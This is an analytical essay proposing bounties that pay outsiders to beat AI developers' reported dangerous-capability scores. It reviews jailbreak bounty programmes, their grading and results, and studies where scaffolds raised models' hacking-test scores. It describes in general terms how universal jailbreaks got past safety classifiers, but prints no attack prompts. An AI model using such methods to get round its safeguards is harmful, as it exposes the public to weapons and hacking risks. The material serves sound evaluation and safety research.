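# Capability-elicitation bounties: paying outsiders to beat reported dangerous-capability scores

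## What a capability-elicitation bounty would pay for

A capability-elicitation bounty is a proposed reward for outsiders who get an AI model to do better on a test of dangerous skills than its developer reported. The idea borrows from the bug bounty, which software firms pay to outsiders who find security flaws, and from the newer jailbreak bounty, which AI companies pay to outsiders who get a model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. When developers release a model, they usually publish its result on each test, the reported score, in a document called a system card. An entrant (the person or team competing) would have to satisfy the organiser, which sets the rules, judges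 entries and pays the reward, that they had beaten the reported score.

### Why a low score matters

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones. For example, they have the model attack a practice network because it would be irresponsible to let it try to disable a hospital's. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can, the developer holds back the release or stops further training until it has dealt with the risk. If it cannot, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous skill and is safe to deploy.

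That last inference assumes that the evaluators thought of the relevant threats, that a model must be able to do the proxy task before it can do the dangerous thing, and that the evaluators got the best performance out of the model. The third assumption matters because a model that fails a badly run test may still have the skill. A bounty for beating reported scores tests only that assumption. If the proxy task was poorly chosen, we learn little about whether the model is dangerous, whether or not anyone beats the score.

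A recent release shows how a judgement about a model's capabilities can affect which safeguards it gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. If its testers had underestimated the model, the public would now be using it with safeguards chosen for a less capable one.

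The score determines the verdict less closely than this may suggest, though. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 review of Anthropic's next system card, the blogger Zvi agreed that the new model should not count as CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer and described such marginal assessments as ultimately a matter of "vibes". A bounty winner would therefore give the developer a better measurement, but the developer would still have to decide what followed from it.

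In some areas there is no longer a reassuring score to beat. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its next model had reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the model had reached Critical and described stronger protections to match. Showing that Astra hacks even better would add evidence about its abilities but would not overturn a finding of safety. A bounty is more useful where a developer still reports that its model falls short of a dangerous level, as Anthropic does for expert-level weapons work.

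### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as prompting the model to plan or to break a problem into parts, giving it access to tools such as a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Evaluators can also train the model further. Most serious tests now put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can take an action, see what happened and choose the next one. A model working this way is called an agent.

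Suppose a task hides a password behind a cipher with 50,000 possible keys. A model that can only write text has to work through the keys one by one in prose, and it fails. If the same model can run Python, it can write a short loop that tries every key in a second or so. Without any change to the model itself, its score on the task goes from zero to full marks.

Real tests can also badly understate what a model can do. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report that an agent run by their own organisation, Palisade Research, solved only 5 of 62 challenges in a hacking competition. They attribute the low score to their scaffold, which they had not designed to interact with external machines, although about two thirds of the challenges required this.

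The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's reported score and the best score that skilled effort could reach with the same model. Nobody observes that best score directly. A test run gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but deciding whether to release the model requires an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score a model will reach. To infer an upper bound from test runs, a developer has to claim that nobody else would have done much better.

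AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. An older experiment had more mixed results. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, which it had not chosen for being dangerous. In a simple scaffold, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain from 30% was not statistically significant.

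METR took the result as tentative evidence that large improvements are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But METR had only limited access to the model and expected "substantial headroom" to remain. Reported scores can also be misleading, because it is easy to test a model badly without knowing it. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one running the same model.

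The score also depends on the inference budget, which is the computing, tokens, attempts or money allowed for each task. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and its agents had stopped improving by that point. On harder tasks, or with later models, scores may still be rising when the budget runs out.

METR's advice to evaluators already contains part of the case for a bounty. In an evaluation protocol published alongside the experiment, METR (2024) proposed a practical standard: elicitation is adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. In companion guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to declare that they do not think another team is likely to do significantly better, and recommends checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try. An elicitation bounty would open that check to any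 team that wanted to enter, and would pay only if the declaration turned out to be wrong.

### Passing safeguards and showing capability

An elicitation bounty would pay outsiders to show that a model is more capable than its developer reported. Existing jailbreak bounties instead pay for ways to get past a model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), for instance, offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on many harmful requests.

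Anthropic's current top models illustrate the difference between getting past a safeguard and beating a reported score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to approved organisations. If an entrant tricks Fable into answering a question that Mythos answers freely, the safeguards have failed, but nobody has learned anything new about what the model can do. If an approved user builds a scaffold in which Mythos completes a task that Anthropic reported it failing, the user has shown that the reported score was too low without getting past any safeguard.

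Evaluators try to measure ability separately from refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. In July 2026 Anthropic described an evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained version refused. Because the refusals are evidence about the safeguards rather than ability, only the helpful-only result could serve as the baseline for an elicitation bounty.

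The distinction is less clear when a developer scores a model that refuses tasks. METR's guidelines class ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, along with bugs and cut-off instructions, because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix such failures or count the runs as successes. If a developer instead leaves refusals in its reported score, an entrant could beat that score with only a jailbreak. That would usefully show that the developer had not measured capability, but the organiser would be paying for something that a jailbreak bounty already buys. The rules of an elicitation bounty would therefore have to state which version of the model produced the baseline, and exclude any score that refusals had lowered.

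A developer can respond to a jailbreak by strengthening a filter, without revising its estimate of what the model can do. But when an entrant beats a reported score, the developer has to ask whether it would still have released the model, and with the same protections, if it had known about the higher score.

### Where the proposal comes from

Patrick Levermore seems to have written the first detailed plan, for the think tank Rethink Priorities, between January and June 2023. He compared several kinds of "safety bounty" and treated "exceeding capability benchmarks" and "eliciting pre-specified negative outputs" as separate grounds for a prize, which is much the same distinction as that between elicitation and jailbreaking. His first recommendation was a bounty for exceeding capability benchmarks. Entrants would have to demonstrate potentially dangerous capabilities beyond those found by testers,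 such as ARC Evals (later METR), who were already working with developers.

An evaluation organisation would run the programme, perhaps with an established bug-bounty platform. The programme would be continuously open to the public, and entrants would use released models through the ordinary public interface. The organiser would publish precise criteria in tiers, with larger prizes for demonstrations that safety researchers considered harder or more informative. It could add near-miss criteria to identify people with a talent for the work. By default, it would publish any entries it judged safe to release.

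Prizes would run from $1,000 to $1 million. Levermore expected to pay out about $500,000 in all and expected nobody to win a top prize. Staff would need four months of full-time work. A researcher would spend one month deciding which criteria the organiser could safely publish, and it would take another three months to publicise the contest and set up a way to receive entries.

These figures are rough guesses. Levermore set the $1 million ceiling at a tenth of the $10 million someone else had suggested for a pilot prize in alignment research, judging that demonstrating new capabilities is valuable but less so than progress on alignment. The budget also depends heavily on the forecast that the top prizes would go unclaimed, because a single one would cost twice the expected total. An organiser would need either to hold much more than $500,000 or to have a funder who would cover a larger payout.

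Levermore's main reason for ranking this design first was that precise criteria make large prizes possible, and that the two together attract skilled people. The main point of comparison was a contest OpenAI held in 2022 for feedback on ChatGPT, which had loose criteria and 20 prizes of $500 in credits. It drew 1,500 entries, and one researcher thought that none of them had told OpenAI's staff anything valuable. The same researcher mostly blamed mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the contest, so this one opinion is weak evidence for the general rule. Levermore also saw drawbacks to the favoured design. Good criteria are hard to write, demanding ones reduce the number of entrants, and a bounty run without a developer's consent could damage the developer's relations with evaluators. The report supported a trial but did not endorse a permanent programme, partly because entrants might cause the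 harms they were looking for.

Two later initiatives came close to the idea. In late 2024 the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered money for new evaluations of autonomous abilities and for better scaffolds. Wang, Arbeid and colleagues wrote in *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding* that the scaffolds were meant to test the full extent of models' abilities. The institute was buying the means of elicitation, and applicants did not have to beat a reported score to be paid. Then, in a call for proposals due to close in April 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy listed "Bounties for beating the evaluation scores that companies report" among the subjects on which it would fund policy or planning work.

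The term "elicitation bounties" dates from May 2025, when Petrov and Volkov proposed them based on two hacking competitions in which AI teams had taken part. Their version differs from Levermore's in that Palisade had teams compete for the highest score they could get, with no developer's published score to beat. Such a contest measures what entrants can do with whatever models they choose. It tests a developer's claim only if the organiser fixes the model and the tasks and makes the reported score the one to beat.

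A web search on 6 December 2026 found no developer, evaluator or government paying people to beat reported dangerous-capability scores. The search was not exhaustive and could easily have missed a private programme.

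## How existing jailbreak bounties work and what carries over

Jailbreak bounties grew out of security bounties, but companies mostly run the two separately. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many developers had excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Anthropic still excludes them from its security bounty, which covers flaws in infrastructure and code. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty for safety problems and instead runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. These campaigns and Anthropic's equivalent are the closest existing precedents for an elicitation bounty.

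### From the target to the payment

Anthropic publishes the terms of its standing programme, so its rules are the easiest to follow from start to finish. The current terms, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), date from 16 March.

Entrants have to get forbidden answers past a set of Anthropic safeguards called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples that Claude generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

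Anthropic gives all accepted participants the same confidential set of harmful questions about biology, and a single technique has to produce detailed answers across the set. The company requires one technique because it expects a non-expert trying to make a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, an assumption stated in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A universal jailbreak would keep working throughout such a project, whereas a trick that worked on only one question would be of little use.

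Researchers apply through an online form. Those Anthropic accepts receive an invitation through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, and free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. They may use this copy only for authorised testing. Anyone else can report a universal jailbreak through a public form, although Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) mentions no reward.

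Anthropic has not published the internal rubric it uses to grade the answers for detail and accuracy, but it has described how it graded a public contest in February 2025. Claude checked each answer for details that a helpful-only model often included when it answered the same question, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. Entrants passed a question if their answer contained enough of these details, and they could use Claude's feedback to try again.

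The automated marking was mostly reliable. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Because a single mark could decide a prize, the company also regraded the work of two people who stopped one question before the end.

Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. The amount depends on how well the answers score on the rubric, and Anthropic alone decides what qualifies.

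Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the models or classifiers, other participants' names, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic is more open in its security bounty, where it supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find and asks them only to coordinate the timing.

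### What Anthropic's bounties have found

The series began in August 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a two-month test with the same top reward. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak.

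The prototype, however, refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use and was expensive to run, so its success was weak evidence of how well a practical product would resist jailbreaks.

Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. The company's main figures cover only the 339 who got past at least one question. Together they spent about 3,700 hours on the system and had more than 300,000 interactions with it. On the third day Anthropic added cash prizes of $10,000 for the first entrant to get past all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

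Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Over the next two days, four entrants did:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and won the $20,000 prize.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass every level and won the $10,000 prize, but without a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was on the borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and passed the last one only after Senft-Grupp had fed in parts of the answer.
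- Andres Aldana also passed every level without a universal jailbreak.

According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the two entrants without a universal or borderline jailbreak, Senft-Grupp and Aldana, combined several individual ones. Neither qualified for an announced prize, but Anthropic paid them too, bringing the total payout to $55,000.

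Anthropic estimated that each winning entry took at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The company later used that average to argue that its top reward, by then $26,000, would pay a skilled person $520 an hour. That rate applies only to people who win. Dividing the $55,000 by the hours that all 339 participants put in gives about $15 an hour.

In the next round, in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entry was by invitation, and both earlier participants and new applicants took part. The round ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme that tested the classifiers on the newly released Claude Opus 4. The bounty and other testing had by then found several ways to extract information about weapons. Most produced much poorer answers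 than an unguarded model would have given, and Anthropic reported that it had a fix for each.

Later versions of the safeguards seem to have held up better. Anthropic's tests of a redesigned system involved more than 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The company also ran an external bounty before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to a Turkish news report, *Claude Fable 5'in güvenlik korumalarının kırıldığı iddia edildi*, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. That summer Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, this time for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities.

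### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI began its own series in 2025. The task in its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was to find one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. The company invited testers it already trusted and took applications from people with experience in security, chemical or biological risk, or red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Applicants had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. The first such prompt would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would earn $10,000.

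OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the next round, opened in April 2026. It cut the set from ten questions to five and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt had to work in a fresh conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first universal jailbreak would again earn $25,000, but OpenAI dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. It could still make smaller awards for partial success. Unless OpenAI chose harder questions, five test whether a technique is universal less well than ten.

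On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned this round into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. It ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July, which left GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI said the programme would cover its frontier models from then on and that it would tell participants about changes, so it may have added newer models without a public announcement. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a November increase in OpenAI's separate security bounty. A news search in early December found no further change to the biology programme.

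OpenAI has not announced how many people participated or whether anyone has won. Its non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, so participants cannot supply this information either. Someone designing an elicitation bounty can therefore copy OpenAI's rules but can learn only from Anthropic's results.

### What an elicitation bounty could reuse

Much of how jailbreak bounties are run would carry over with little change. An organiser could give vetted entrants a fixed set of proxy tasks, as Anthropic gives its participants a fixed set of biology questions. Like Anthropic, it could keep the set confidential, because a reader can learn what to look for from questions that probe for weapons knowledge.

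The requirement that one technique work on every question would also be worth keeping. In the February 2025 contest, entrants who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours of work to answer the eighth, so their methods did not simply carry over. An entrant in an elicitation bounty might similarly build a scaffold that helps with only three of fifty tasks. The organiser could guard against this by requiring a single setup to raise the score on the whole evaluation.

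The organiser would have to be more careful about feedback. On the sixth question of the contest, entrants needed at least 40 rounds of marks from the grader before they passed. Anthropic acknowledged that a real attacker would not have this help, but the test was still largely valid because the resulting jailbreak got harmful information out of the system. In an elicitation bounty, 40 rounds of marks on one task might let an entrant work out the solution and write it into the scaffold, which would raise the score even though the model had done nothing new.

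Vetting carries over more easily. Both companies already check applicants' experience and have groups of approved testers who have signed confidentiality agreements. An elicitation bounty for biology or hacking could start with these testers, though it might also need people who are better at building agents than at disguising requests.

A platform such as HackerOne could handle invitations and submissions. Anthropic requires participants to open their model accounts with an email address that HackerOne issues, which makes authorised testing easier to tell from an attack. This rule would be just as useful in an elicitation bounty, where an entrant might spend weeks having a model break into practice networks.

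The confidentiality terms would need rewriting. It makes sense to keep a jailbreak secret while the developer repairs the safeguard. But a reported score is a public statement about what a model can do, and people who relied on it need to know if it is too low. Under terms like Anthropic's, a winner could not tell them without the company's permission. An organiser could keep dangerous methods private and still publish that someone had beaten the score and by how much.

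### Paying for a higher score

Judging an entry in a jailbreak bounty is close to pass-or-fail, although some cases are disputable, such as Senft-Grupp's, and Anthropic varies the payment with the quality of the answers. The organiser knows roughly what complete success looks like, because it can put the same questions to a helpful-only model and read the answers. An elicitation bounty has no such answers for comparison, because entrants are trying to get a result that the developer never got. It also has no natural threshold for success. If a model completed 40 of 100 tasks in the developer's test, the organiser has to decide whether a prize should require 41, 45 or 60.

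A single fixed target would also give entrants little reason to go beyond it. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, the pass mark averaged 4.4 points over the eight questions. Passing answers averaged 4.8, while the helpful-only model averaged 7.0. On the last question, passing answers averaged exactly the 5 points they needed. Anthropic thinks passing answers scored no higher largely because entrants moved on as soon as they passed. If an elicitation bounty paid a fixed sum for completing 50 tasks, its entrants would have the same reason to stop at 50. The organiser would learn that the elicitation gap was at least ten tasks, but not how large it was.

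Paying only the first person to reach the target, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, would make this worse, because anyone who took time to improve an entry would risk losing to a faster rival. Payments that rise with the score would give entrants a reason to keep improving their entries.

The marks are also low because jailbreaks can make a model perform worse. Anthropic found that some techniques reduced its model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as little as 32%. The model has to decode ciphers, solve riddles or piece together fragments as well as answer the question. The effect varies. On one of the eight contest questions, the passing jailbreaks scored slightly higher on average than the helpful-only model, perhaps because that average left out failed attempts. Still, a company that already runs a jailbreak bounty cannot assume the winning answers show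 the best its model can do. They will often show less capability than its own helpful-only tests.

#### Fixing a bypass and living with a capability

Developers can often repair a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic tested this by having language models write many variations on known attacks and training its classifiers on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deployment could add days. The company did much the same after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an improved classifier then blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Both times, the classifiers also blocked more harmless requests. But after such a repair, the jailbreak that a bounty paid for loses most of its value to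 attackers, and participants can go back to searching for weaknesses in a stronger system.

A newly discovered capability does not go away like this. Suppose an entrant builds a scaffold that doubles a model's success rate on hacking tasks. Anyone who can run the same model without restrictions can get the same result for as long as the model exists. The developer can add filters, limit who has access or withdraw the model. These measures may protect well against misuse, but they don't make the original score correct. If the weights are available to download, the developer cannot apply these measures to copies people already have. Further training might remove the skill, but the result would be a different model that needed its own evaluation.

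#### A baseline that moves

During the February 2025 contest, Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same system. The organiser of an elicitation bounty could likewise fix the model and the tasks, but elicitation methods would still improve as researchers build better scaffolds and learn what a particular model responds to. A score that was the best anyone could achieve in June might be easy to beat in December, even if the original testers did nothing wrong.

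A win in December would still matter, because the model would now be more dangerous than its system card suggests, but it would be poor evidence that the June evaluation had been careless. METR's standard is whether another team could quickly do better, which makes most sense when applied to the methods of the time. An organiser who wants to check the developer's work would therefore have to limit entrants to tools that existed when the developer ran its test. An organiser who instead wants to track what the model can do today should allow any tool and raise the baseline after each win.

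Progress in other tools can make an old jailbreak less worrying, unlike an old capability score, which becomes less reassuring as elicitation methods improve. Anthropic's draft severity scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have counted as serious. A jailbreak that did the same today would rate zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

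#### What a win costs the developer

For $35,000 or $50,000, a developer can learn of a bypass before criminals find it and repair its product. A bypass can still interrupt sales, as when the Amazon report led to government restrictions and a suspension of Fable 5 that lasted more than two weeks, but an improved classifier helped return that model to the market. If a higher dangerous-capability score puts a model over a danger threshold, however, the developer may need much heavier safeguards and may have no acceptable way to sell the model at all.

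This makes it harder to leave the judging to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve discretion over awards in their jailbreak bounties, which is tolerable because they generally want good reports and need researchers to keep submitting them. In an elicitation bounty, the developer would be judging evidence against its own published assessment, perhaps with revenue from a new model at stake. Levermore proposed putting an evaluation organisation in charge, and this conflict of interest is a strong reason to do so.

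Anthropic's early rounds tested safeguards before the company deployed them, and an elicitation bounty could also open before a model's release. If an outsider beat the reported score then, the developer could delay the launch or strengthen its safeguards without having to withdraw a model that customers already relied on.

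## Results from outsiders who beat reported scores

An elicitation bounty is only worth running if outsiders can get higher scores from a model than those reported. They have done this several times in hacking tests, sometimes by a wide margin and after only a few weeks of work. But the scores they beat mostly came from academics, or from companies testing other companies' models. A bounty would pay outsiders to beat a developer's score for its own model on the same tasks, and none of the cases below is an example of that.

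### Two hacking tests from 2024

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests it had run on models from several companies. One part gave each model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that in their current form they "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. The model had to reply with only the input, and could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model browse the code, do calculations in Python and watch the program run in a debugger, and it automatically checked whether an attack had worked. The model had up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps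 each.

Some of the tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it and overwrites neighbouring memory. Meta had reported an average score of 5% on these tests for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Naptime raised it to 100%. Extra attempts explain only a little of the increase. With Meta's prompt, 20 attempts brought the score to 20%, and the successful attempts earned only partial credit. With Naptime, a single attempt scored 71%.

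The same scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, which scored 19% with Meta's prompt and 21% with Naptime when given 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence. They also noticed that neither prompt told the model to look for a vulnerability, and that this omission hurt smaller models. Adding one sentence with that instruction raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 26% to 72%. They expected it to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too.

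Naptime's other well-known result is a rise from 24% to 76% on tests that Meta called advanced memory corruption, where the model has to crash the program. Much of that gain came from somewhere other than the scaffold:

- The 24% was Meta's best score for any model. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 76% with Naptime, had originally scored 16%.
- Google added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. This alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt, from 16% to 32%, because the test now registered crashes that it had been missing.
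- Many of the programs had an easy flaw that Meta had not intended. When Google removed it, Naptime's score fell from 76% to 55%.

On the corrected test, with 20 attempts each, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with Meta's prompt and 55% with the Naptime scaffold. The scaffold raised the score by 23 percentage points, less than half the headline gain of 52. With one attempt each, it raised the score by only six points.

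Google had not found the highest score the models could reach either. On the original version of the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 60% to 68% when it had 40 attempts instead of 20, and to 76% when it could take 32 steps instead of 16. Even so, Glazunov and Brand did not think models had become dangerous. They wrote that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, partly because real research involves working out where to look in a large system, while the test programs always contained a bug.

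InterCode-CTF is an easier test. It consists of 100 "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges, in which players exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The paper *InterCode* (2023) introduced the collection, which comes from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. In the first published results, GPT-4 solved 40 of the challenges. Google DeepMind later used the collection in its dangerous-capability evaluations, where Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81.

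Palisade took up the test in late 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports 81 of 85 challenges solved, or 95%. The team excluded another 15 they considered unsolvable, mostly because the agent could not reach the websites involved.

Most of Palisade's changes were mundane. Its baseline, modelled on the original scaffold, showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result off at 500 characters. The new scaffold showed the model everything it had done and up to 3,500 characters of each result. Palisade also installed common hacking tools, including some the model had tried to use when they were missing. It raised the turn limit from 10 to 30 and used an OpenAI feature that keeps replies in a valid format. The model also wrote down its thinking before each action, made a plan partway through, and had up to five attempts at each challenge.

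When Palisade undid several of these changes one at a time, it solved three to eight fewer challenges each time. The reply format mattered most. More elaborate ideas did not help. A scaffold that explored several lines of attack in parallel did not beat the simpler one, and another research team that had built special interactive tools for its agent had solved only 72 of 100.

GPT-4o's 95% score used plans written by o1-preview, another OpenAI model. GPT-4o scored 92% when it wrote its own plans. Petrov and Volkov later described this as an improvement from 40% with GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. In Palisade's baseline scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the challenges with one attempt and 50% with ten. The new scaffold reached 92% with five attempts, so at least 42 points of the gain did not come from retries.

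Some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. Palisade saw agents submit flags that belonged to other challenges, so it tested the agent by having it submit flags without solving anything. The agent got nine right. Seven of these took it only one or two turns. Palisade took this as a sign that the challenges were easy, but still suspected that OpenAI's models had seen part of the collection. But any memorised flags would have been just as available to GPT-4o in the old scaffold, so they are unlikely to account for most of the gain.

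Neither case is strong evidence that outsiders would beat a developer that had tried hard. Meta used one fixed prompt for models from several companies, and InterCode's academic creators were introducing a benchmark and had no release decision to make. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that research on AI capabilities typically makes claims about a model without saying how the researchers elicited its performance, so the results describe only one testing set-up. DeepMind's 29% on InterCode-CTF is closer to what a bounty would target, because DeepMind was testing its own model for danger. But Palisade beat that score with an OpenAI model, so its result doesn't show how much better Gemini 1.0 might have done.

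In METR's experiment with GPT-4, however, extra work on tools and prompts brought no statistically significant gain. A bounty aimed at a well-run evaluation might often end the same way.

### Palisade's competitions in March 2025

Palisade then opened the work to outsiders. From 14 to 16 March 2025, it ran AI vs. Humans with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests. AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does by taking it apart). Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes. A week later, it ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, which had a more varied set of 62 challenges.

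| Agent | Run by | Solved in AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Solved in Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Team from a leading AI developer | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual entry | 14 | Did not enter |
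| Palisade ReAct&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

In the first contest, CAI came 20th of 403 registered teams, in the top 5%, and was in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved anything. It might have placed higher, because *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that it was sixth overall when its developers paused it after three hours. Petrov and Volkov write that the AI teams far exceeded their expectations and take this as a sign of the power of crowdsourcing.

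The table supports that reading less than it seems to, because Palisade's own entry also solved 19 challenges. The outsiders were faster in one case, but none solved more. Palisade's entry was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used off the shelf with a prompt telling it to solve hacking challenges. Palisade could have learned that AI could solve 19 of the 20 by running that agent, without holding a contest.

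Part of the surprise also came from Palisade underestimating how well its own agent would do on these challenges. Palisade had chosen them by trying ReAct&Plan, its older agent from the InterCode work, on similar tasks, and aimed for a set of which AI could solve about half. In the contest, ReAct&Plan solved 14 of 20.

Cyber Apocalypse was much harder for the agents. CAI solved 32% of the challenges, down from 95% in the first contest, and Palisade's three agents each solved between two and five. Petrov and Volkov blame Palisade's poor results on scaffolds that weren't built to interact with external machines. The first contest didn't reveal this weakness because it included only challenges that an agent could complete on its own computer. The weakness can be only part of the explanation, though, because about 20 of the 62 Cyber Apocalypse challenges needed no other machine, and Palisade's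 best agent solved at most five of those.

This second contest is better evidence for a bounty, because an outside team, CAI, solved four times as many challenges as the best agent from the organiser, Palisade. Palisade would have badly underestimated AI's abilities if it had relied on its own agents. The result still does not show how an outsider would do against a serious in-house effort, because Palisade's agents did not suit the contest. Palisade also let teams use different models, so some of CAI's advantage may have come from its model. A proper control would have given a competent in-house team the same model, challenges and time, and recorded its score before the contest began.

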